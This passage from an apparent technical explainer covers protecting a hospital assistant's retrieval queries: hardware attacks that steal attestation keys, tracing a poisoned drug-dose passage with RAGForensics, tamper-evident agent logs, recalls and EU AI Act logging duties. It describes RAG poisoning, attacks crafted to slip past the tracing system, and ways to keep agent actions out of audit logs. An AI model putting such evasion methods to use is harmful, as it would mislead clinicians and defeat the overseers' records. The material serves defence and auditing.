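The publisher may own the machine that is supposed to hide the queries from it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access can defeat this protection. Their device sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they built theirs from secondhand parts for under $1,000.

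The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By matching repeated patterns, Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. They could then sign a valid attestation for a program running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running work on an unprotected graphics processor, and extracted secret keys from a protected AMD system.

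A publisher with a stolen attestation key could read every question and skip the filter, while the hospital's software would still receive valid signatures. The full scan of the corpus wouldn't help, because the publisher would already have the question. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks out of scope, and Intel has said that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

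The hospital could instead require the publisher to run its program in a cloud company's data center and verify the machine's location. Chuang and colleagues report that some TEE services are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. The hospital would then rely on the publisher and the cloud company not to collude, much as it would with two-server PIR.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes further precautions for the part of its service that runs in Google's data centers. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of all the hardware. For components that could expose user data, it requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key should no longer be enough. Apple also says it doesn't rely solely on the processors' protection against side channels, indirect signals such as timing and memory use that can reveal what a program is doing.

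Some side-channel attacks don't require physical access. Meta notes that AMD excludes attacks in which one program infers another's memory use from its effects on the processor's cache. In a retrieval system, memory use could reveal which passages the program read. Other measures can reduce this risk, including software that behaves the same way whatever the question.

Mistakes in ordinary software have caused breaches too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent cases at companies that run models in TEEs. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the TEE worked as intended, but the attested program had an unprotected administrative route. In November 2026, an attacker reached it through a second bug and ran malicious code. Volunteer reviewers had noticed as early as August that the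 route needed no password, but missed the two flaws that made the attack possible.

The NEAR AI breach is relevant to screening because the attestation correctly identified the program, but the program was unsafe. Reviewers of a retrieval program with a search engine, a document parser and several models would have a lot of code to examine, and they would have to review it again after every update.

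### Which assumptions does each method need?

*SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yaluhin, 2026) compares the main ways of protecting data during retrieval and inference on speed, quality of results and how well their security assumptions fit real use. Yaluhin finds that no family of methods does well on more than two of the three. This includes trusted hardware, because every scheme in the survey ignores the side channels to which it is most exposed.

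| | Filter under homomorphic encryption | Filter in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| The question stays private if | The encryption holds and the client protects its key | The hardware holds, the program has no leaks and nobody with physical access attacks the machine |
| The filter really runs if | The server follows the protocol | The attestation is genuine and covers the filter and its settings |
| Who learns of a rejection | The client | The client, and anyone the program reports to |
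| Main cost | Encrypted models that can be 10 to 1,000 times slower | Special hardware, and 25 to 38 percent more time in Jin and colleagues' tests |

A dishonest publisher can easily skip an encrypted filter, but it still can't read the question, except for what it can infer from the client's reactions. With a TEE, one stolen key can both expose the question and disable the filter. But a dishonest publisher that can't break the hardware or exploit the program can't skip an attested filter.

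Yaluhin also finds that no design yet keeps a pipeline confidential from query to answer. Pisces is meant to pass its encrypted selection to an encrypted model, so Yaluhin may be applying a stricter standard than Pisces's designers would. The commercial services described above protect the model's computation, but the publisher would still see the query if an assistant running in one of them searched the publisher's ordinary server.

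This gap matters less to a hospital that generates answers on its own machines, because only retrieval and screening need protection. A clinic that rents its model would also have to protect passages as they travel from the publisher to the model host. In principle, the publisher's TEE could send them directly to the model's TEE after each had verified the other, as machines within Google's service already do. The clinic would then depend on two sets of hardware and software, and a failure in either could expose the patient's details.

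## What can logs and audits recover afterwards?

An altered dose can get past the publisher's scan, the auditor's review and the hospital's filter. Suppose a clinician notices in April that the maximum dose the assistant states for the blood thinner is twice the label's maximum. The hospital then has to find the passage behind the answer, learn who changed it, and work out which patients and other hospitals it may have affected.

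With private retrieval, the publisher and the hospital each hold part of the evidence. The table covers the case where the hospital fetches passages by PIR, checks them against a digest and runs its own model.

| Information | Can the publisher record it? | Can the hospital record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account, time and size of each request | Yes | Yes |
| Version of the corpus | Yes | Yes, as a digest |
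| Who changed each passage, and when | Yes | No |
| Question | No | Yes |
| Passages fetched | No | Yes |
| Proof that the passages are genuine | Only that it sent one | Yes |
| Filter's verdict | No | Yes |
| Model's answer | No | Yes |
| Other hospitals that fetched the same passage | No | No |

The publisher's edit history may show that an account doubled the dose on March 3, but nobody has a list of the hospitals that have fetched the entry since.

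### Tracing a wrong answer to a passage

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that starts from a wrong answer and looks for the passages that caused it. It is meant for the owner of an ordinary RAG system, whose users can report a wrong answer along with the question. When the RAG system retrieves five passages per question, RAGForensics works as follows.

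1. The system searches the corpus with the reported question and takes the five best passages.
2. It gives a language model the question, the wrong answer and one passage at a time. The model has to judge whether the passage tries to induce that answer, regardless of whether the answer is correct.
3. The system removes every passage that gets a yes and counts the others as harmless.
4. It searches again without the removed passages, and stops once it has found five harmless ones.

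In the hospital's case, the first search returns the altered entry and four others. The model flags the altered entry because it states the doubled dose. The second search adds the passage that had ranked sixth, and if it is harmless, the system stops. RAGForensics is more likely than a corpus scanner to catch this entry because the clinician has already established that the answer is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three attacks and three collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination and five planted passages per question. It classified 97.4 to 99.6 percent of the passages correctly. It missed at most 3.2 percent of the planted ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 percent of the harmless ones. A simpler method, prompting the model to explain which passages it had used, was right 83.4 to 100 percent of the time.

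Attackers who knew about the system didn't do much better. Some added a sentence claiming that the planted text would lead to the correct answer, and others hid the correct answer inside it. The system still classified at least 96.4 percent of passages correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors instead of one chosen answer. They also planted at least five passages per question in every test, so the results don't show how well it finds a single altered entry.

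The method also depends on honest reports. The model doesn't check whether the reported answer is true, so if someone reported the correct dose as wrong, it would probably flag the genuine entry. Zhang and colleagues check for errors that come from the language model itself by asking the question again without the flagged passages. If the answer stays the same, they conclude that no attack caused it. This wouldn't expose a false report, because removing the only entry with the correct dose would probably change the answer. An editor should therefore read each flagged passage before deleting it.

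### Investigating in private or disclosing one query

Under PIR, the publisher can't run RAGForensics alone because it has neither the question nor the wrong answer. The hospital has both and can run the judging model on its own machines. If it kept the five passages, it would need to fetch only lower-ranked ones, from one if a single passage was bad to five if all of them were.

The number of extra requests would reveal roughly how many bad passages the hospital had found, so the hospital should fetch a fixed number, say 15, at a scheduled time.

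If the hospital investigates privately, a new search might return a corrected entry and a harmless answer, because the corpus may have changed since March. The hospital can still examine the passages it saved, but it can search the old version only if the publisher has kept it available. It also can't remove the bad entry from the corpus, so other hospitals will keep receiving it.

The hospital could instead give the publisher the question and the wrong answer. The publisher could then run RAGForensics on its own copy of the corpus, correct the entry for everyone, and check what else the same account had edited. This would reveal one query to the publisher. The hospital's other queries would stay private unless it also handed over an encryption key it had used for them.

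For the doubled dose, the hospital would do better to trace the passage privately and report only the passage and the error. The publisher would learn that someone at the hospital had probably read the entry, but not that the patient was also taking an antifungal drug. If the publisher needed a question to test its search, the hospital could write one that retrieved the same entry but left out the patient's details.

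### What the hospital should write down

The hospital's own records limit how good a private investigation can be. The hospital could write a log entry for each passage it fetches.

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Receipt number, which the publisher adds to each reply | Reveals missing entries |
| Time | Connects the entry to a patient's visit |
| Corpus digest | Identifies the version that the passage came from |
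| Salted hash of the passage | Fixes the exact text without revealing it |
| Filter's verdict | Shows whether the software accepted the passage |
| Hash of the previous entry | Reveals later changes to the log |

The hospital would encrypt the question, passage, proof and answer and store them separately. It could then give the log to an auditor without exposing any patient's details.

An ordinary hash wouldn't hide the passage from a publisher that obtained the log, because the publisher could hash all 300,000 passages in a few seconds and look for a match.

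To prevent this, the hospital can add a salt, which is a random value r, before hashing:

c = H(passage ‖ r)

Here ‖ means that one string follows the other. Each entry uses a new 256-bit r, so the publisher would have to guess both the passage and r, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Entries for the same passage also get different hashes, so a reader can't see that two clinicians looked up the same drug. The hospital can later prove what an entry refers to by revealing the passage and r. It can't pass off another text as the original, because that would require finding a different passage and r with the same hash.

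The salt must stay secret. If the hospital stored salts next to the hashes, as websites often do with passwords, the publisher could try all 300,000 passages with each salt. A deliberately slow hash wouldn't give enough protection if the salts were exposed. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data*, suggest a slow function to protect short identifiers that an attacker might guess. But if each guess took a tenth of a second, the publisher could still go through all 300,000 passages in a little over eight hours.

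The verdict needs protection too, because an entry marked "rejected" would narrow down the possible passages, just as a retry does. The hospital can prevent this by hashing the verdict together with the passage and the salt.

### Making the log hard to alter

Each log entry contains a hash of the one before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 501, so they have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. A hospital that wanted to hide a mistake could do this, because it controls the whole log. Someone outside the hospital has to hold a recent hash to detect this.

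*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a log of this kind for AI agents. Each entry covers one action, including what the agent proposed, who or what approved it, what happened, and a hash of each source it had retrieved. The recorder collects entries into batches and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then combines the tree's root Mₜ with the result for the previous batch:

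Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

The recorder publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, where the hospital can't change it. An auditor can later use the result to check whether an entry was in the log at that time. In tests on synthetic data, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different histories to different people, with no false alarms.

Recording an entry took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, and publishing the results for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 cost $2.30. A hospital that fetched 2,500 passages a day would need about 470 megabytes of storage and $21 a year. It would publish a result about once an hour, so an intruder could secretly rewrite only the entries recorded since the last publication. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that a blockchain is most useful when the parties haven't agreed on whom to trust. If the hospital and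 the publisher already rely on the same auditor, the hospital can send the results to that auditor instead.

The recorder also encrypts each entry's details with a separate key, so the hospital could let an auditor open three entries out of a thousand without exposing the rest. But the recorder derives all the keys in a batch from one batch key, and a court that ordered the hospital to hand over that key could open every entry in the batch.

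If the assistant keeps notes between conversations, it might save a false dose it retrieved in March and repeat it in May without searching again. A log of retrievals would then have no entry for the May answer.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording every point where information moves, such as when a passage enters the model's context or when the model saves a note. Each record identifies the input, the output and the original source of the information. An auditor could trace the answer in May back to the note, and from there to the altered passage.

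Researchers tested whether records of a run could identify the exact step that caused a fault, using 120 runs with deliberate faults and 120 without. Their own method, which uses full records, identified the step in 98.3 percent of the faulty runs, compared with 16.7 percent for a log of tool calls and 10.8 percent for a standard tracing format. When they removed the links between inputs and outputs, their method's success rate fell to 48.3 percent. They chose the faults themselves, so real incidents will probably be harder to trace.

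Shah and Kathrotia suggest protecting sensitive identifiers with keyed hashes, which use one secret key for many entries. These would also prevent the publisher from matching passages, and they make the log easier to search. But the same passage always gets the same hash, so anyone reading the log could count how often each hash recurs. For example, the most frequent hash in a cardiology department's log probably belongs to a passage about a common heart drug.

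*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found that few reported tamper-evident records. It lists privacy-preserving auditing as an open problem.

### Proving a report to someone else

When the hospital reports the doubled dose, the publisher might reply that the hospital made the passage up. If the digest is a Merkle root that the publisher has signed, the hospital can disprove this by showing the passage and the 19 digests that connect it to the root. This proves that the doubled dose was in the corpus, which is usually all the publisher needs to know.

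It doesn't prove that the hospital fetched the passage, which could matter if a patient sued. Encrypted messaging services have a similar problem when a user reports an abusive message that the service couldn't read. They can solve it with message franking, which *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025) describes. The sender's software encrypts the message in a way that commits the sender to its content, and the service attaches a tag to the encrypted message. To report it, the recipient gives the service the encrypted message, its key and the tag. This prevents recipients from reporting messages that nobody sent and senders from sending messages that can't be reported.

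*Outside Looking In* (2022) argues that a participant who chooses to reveal a message doesn't break the promise of private conversation. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that discloses one of its own queries.

Franking could be adapted to private retrieval in three steps.

1. The hospital creates a new key for each request and sends a salted hash of that key with the request.
2. The publisher signs the encrypted request, the key's hash, its encrypted reply and the corpus digest.
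3. In a dispute, the hospital gives an arbitrator the signed package, the key and the salt. The arbitrator checks the key against its hash and decrypts the request and the reply.

The hash in the first step prevents the hospital from searching for a different key that would turn the reply into another text. The arbitrator must be independent, because otherwise the publisher would be judging a complaint about itself. For the same reason, the publisher should use a signature that anyone can check, whereas a messaging service can use a tag that only it can check.

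A genuine report can still mislead by leaving out messages. In Namavari and Ristenpart's example, Bob answers one of Alice's messages. If Alice leaves that message out of her report, Bob seems to be mocking her about a loss. In their system, the service counts the messages each person sends and receives, and includes the counts in its tags. Moderators can then see where messages are missing from a report.

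The receipt numbers in the hospital's log have the same purpose. If the log goes from 4,811 to 4,813, an auditor knows that one entry is missing. The missing entry might show that another passage stated the correct dose, or that the hospital's filter had rejected the altered one. The publisher learns nothing new from the numbers, because it already counts the hospital's requests. But the hospital also has to log its spare and dummy requests, or they will leave gaps in the numbering.

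A customer may instead claim that the publisher's search should have returned a different passage. V3DB is designed for such disputes. The publisher commits to each version of its corpus and answers queries without a proof. If a customer challenges a result, the publisher produces a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the agreed search on the committed version.

Qiu and colleagues needed 0.8 seconds to prove a search on a small index with room for 8,192 vectors. Proving a search on a larger index, with room for 65,536 longer vectors, took 24 seconds and 447 gibibytes of memory. Checking either proof took about a hundredth of a second. Proving a search on a collection of a million short vectors took 6.7 seconds in one setting.

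V3DB doesn't hide the query, so the hospital could use PIR for routine searches and reveal a query only when it disputed the result. The private search would have to follow the same procedure as V3DB's. Otherwise, the proof would show what V3DB's search returns, not what the hospital should have received.

### Recording every fetch in a log that its host can't read

This assumes that the hospital keeps an honest log. Hicks and colleagues designed VAMS for settings where an auditor can't simply trust the people who access sensitive data, such as police requesting phone records or researchers using medical files. Each request goes into a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. VAMS encrypts the details so that only the auditor and the person whose data was requested can read them, and it gives each entry an identifier that others can't link to any other entry.

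In private retrieval, an outside company could host such a log, with the entries encrypted for the hospital and its auditor. The publisher could refuse to answer a request until it saw a new entry, but it couldn't tell whether the entry named the requested passage, because both the entry and the request would be encrypted. VAMS also fails if the data's requester and provider collude, since they can bypass the log. A hospital and a publisher usually have different interests, but both might prefer to leave no record after a serious error.

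Larch, a system described in *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023), addresses the problem of false log entries for website logins. It splits each login secret between the user's device and a log service, so that neither can log in alone. Before the log service does its part, it receives an encrypted record of the website's name and cryptographic assurance that the record is valid. The website's identity stays hidden from the log service. Someone who takes over the device can't log in without leaving a record that the user can later decrypt. A login takes 74 to 150 milliseconds, not counting some preparation for one of the three login methods.

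In a similar design for PIR, the client would send each request with an encrypted log entry and a zero-knowledge proof that the entry and the request refer to the same passage. The publisher would check the proof before answering. Even an intruder who controlled the hospital's assistant would then leave an accurate record of each request. The protocols described earlier don't include this step, and the extra proof would make each request slower.

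With passwords, Larch can guarantee a record only of an intruder's first login to each site, because the intruder then knows the password. Retrieval logs would have a similar limitation in the square-grid form of PIR. Each reply contains 548 passages, and an intruder could keep them all, but the log would record only one.

### Recalling a bad passage

RAGForensics can prevent further wrong answers by removing the passages that caused them, but someone still has to find the patients already affected. The publisher doesn't know which hospitals fetched the altered entry, so it can send the same recall notice to all its customers. Each hospital then checks its own records, and the publisher doesn't learn which ones find a match.

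A notice should identify the passage, include the false and correct text, and list the digests of every version that contained the error. Suppose the false dose was in the corpus from March 3 to April 14. At 2,500 passages a day, the hospital has about 105,000 log entries from those six weeks. It can hash the false text with the salt from each entry and compare the results, which should take about a second. For each match, it decrypts the stored question and answer to find the patient. Some matches will be spare passages that the model never read, so the encrypted part of the entry should also record which passages the model used.

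The hospital's response to a recall can reveal what it had fetched. If it requested the corrected entry a minute after the notice, the publisher could guess that it had fetched the faulty one, so the notice should contain the full corrected text. A malicious publisher could also send one hospital a false recall for an HIV drug and see whether it reacted. Hospitals can detect this by comparing the notices they receive, as they can with digests.

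The publisher or a regulator may want to know how many hospitals a bad passage reached. Hospitals could report to an auditor, who would publish only the total. VAMS includes a way to check such figures, in which the auditor publishes each answer under an identifier that only the hospital concerned can recognize. Every hospital can then confirm that its answer is there, and anyone can recompute the total.

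### What a log can't show

A chain of hashes protects entries once they are in the log, but it can't show that the software recorded everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Shah and Kathrotia describe several ways an attacker might keep an action out of the log, including steering the agent toward a tool that isn't logged. Receipt numbers would reveal a missing request to the publisher, but not that the assistant had reused an old passage from the hospital's own storage.

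The log may also contain false entries. An intruder who controls the hospital's software can record that the filter accepted a passage it never checked, or store a harmless answer in place of the one the clinician saw. The hash chain will then protect the false entry just as it protects the true ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their system can guarantee only the entries it recorded before an intruder took over. The larch-style design would prevent a false record of which passage the client requested, but not of what happened to the passage afterwards.

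Even an accurate log doesn't prove that a passage caused an answer. Wang and colleagues distinguish between evidence that supports a conclusion and events that influenced it. If the model read the altered entry and gave the doubled dose, the entry is the likely cause, but the model might have made the same mistake without it. The hospital can test this by running the question again on the saved passages, both with and without the altered entry. It should use the same version of the model and repeat the test several times, because language models don't always give the same answer twice.

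Finally, the records don't show everything people did with an answer. The clinician may have told a colleague the false dose or copied it into a treatment plan. A recall in April also can't undo a hemorrhage a patient had in March. If twice the dose of a drug can kill, the hospital still needs a check before treatment, such as having a pharmacist compare the dose with the drug's label.

### Which records does the law require?

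As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Companies that supply these systems and organizations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027. The National Law Review gives the previous date as August 2, 2026, and notes that separate rules cover AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The date for those products is now August 2, 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act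 will take full effect.

The hospital's deadline depends on what its assistant does. Software that recommends a dose for a particular patient may well count as a medical device, and the 2028 date would then probably apply. A tool that only finds passages in a reference work may not be high-risk. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule already requires hospitals to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic health information.

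Query privacy doesn't seem to conflict with the AI Act's logging duties, which fall on the assistant's supplier and the hospital. A publisher that only delivers passages probably wouldn't need to see the questions. A publisher that also supplied the assistant would have logging duties of its own, but it could design the software to keep the logs on the hospital's machines.

The hospital also can't keep everything forever, because European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Salted hashes make deletion easier, because the hospital can erase an old question, passage, answer and salt but leave the log entry in place. The chain of hashes will still be valid, but nobody will be able to tell which passage the entry refers to.

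A hospital can't check a log entry against a recall once it has erased the details needed to match them. If it erases these details after six months and the publisher of a drug reference discovers a dose that has been wrong for eight months, the hospital can't identify the patients from the first two. For a drug reference, it should probably keep the details for longer than the legal minimum.
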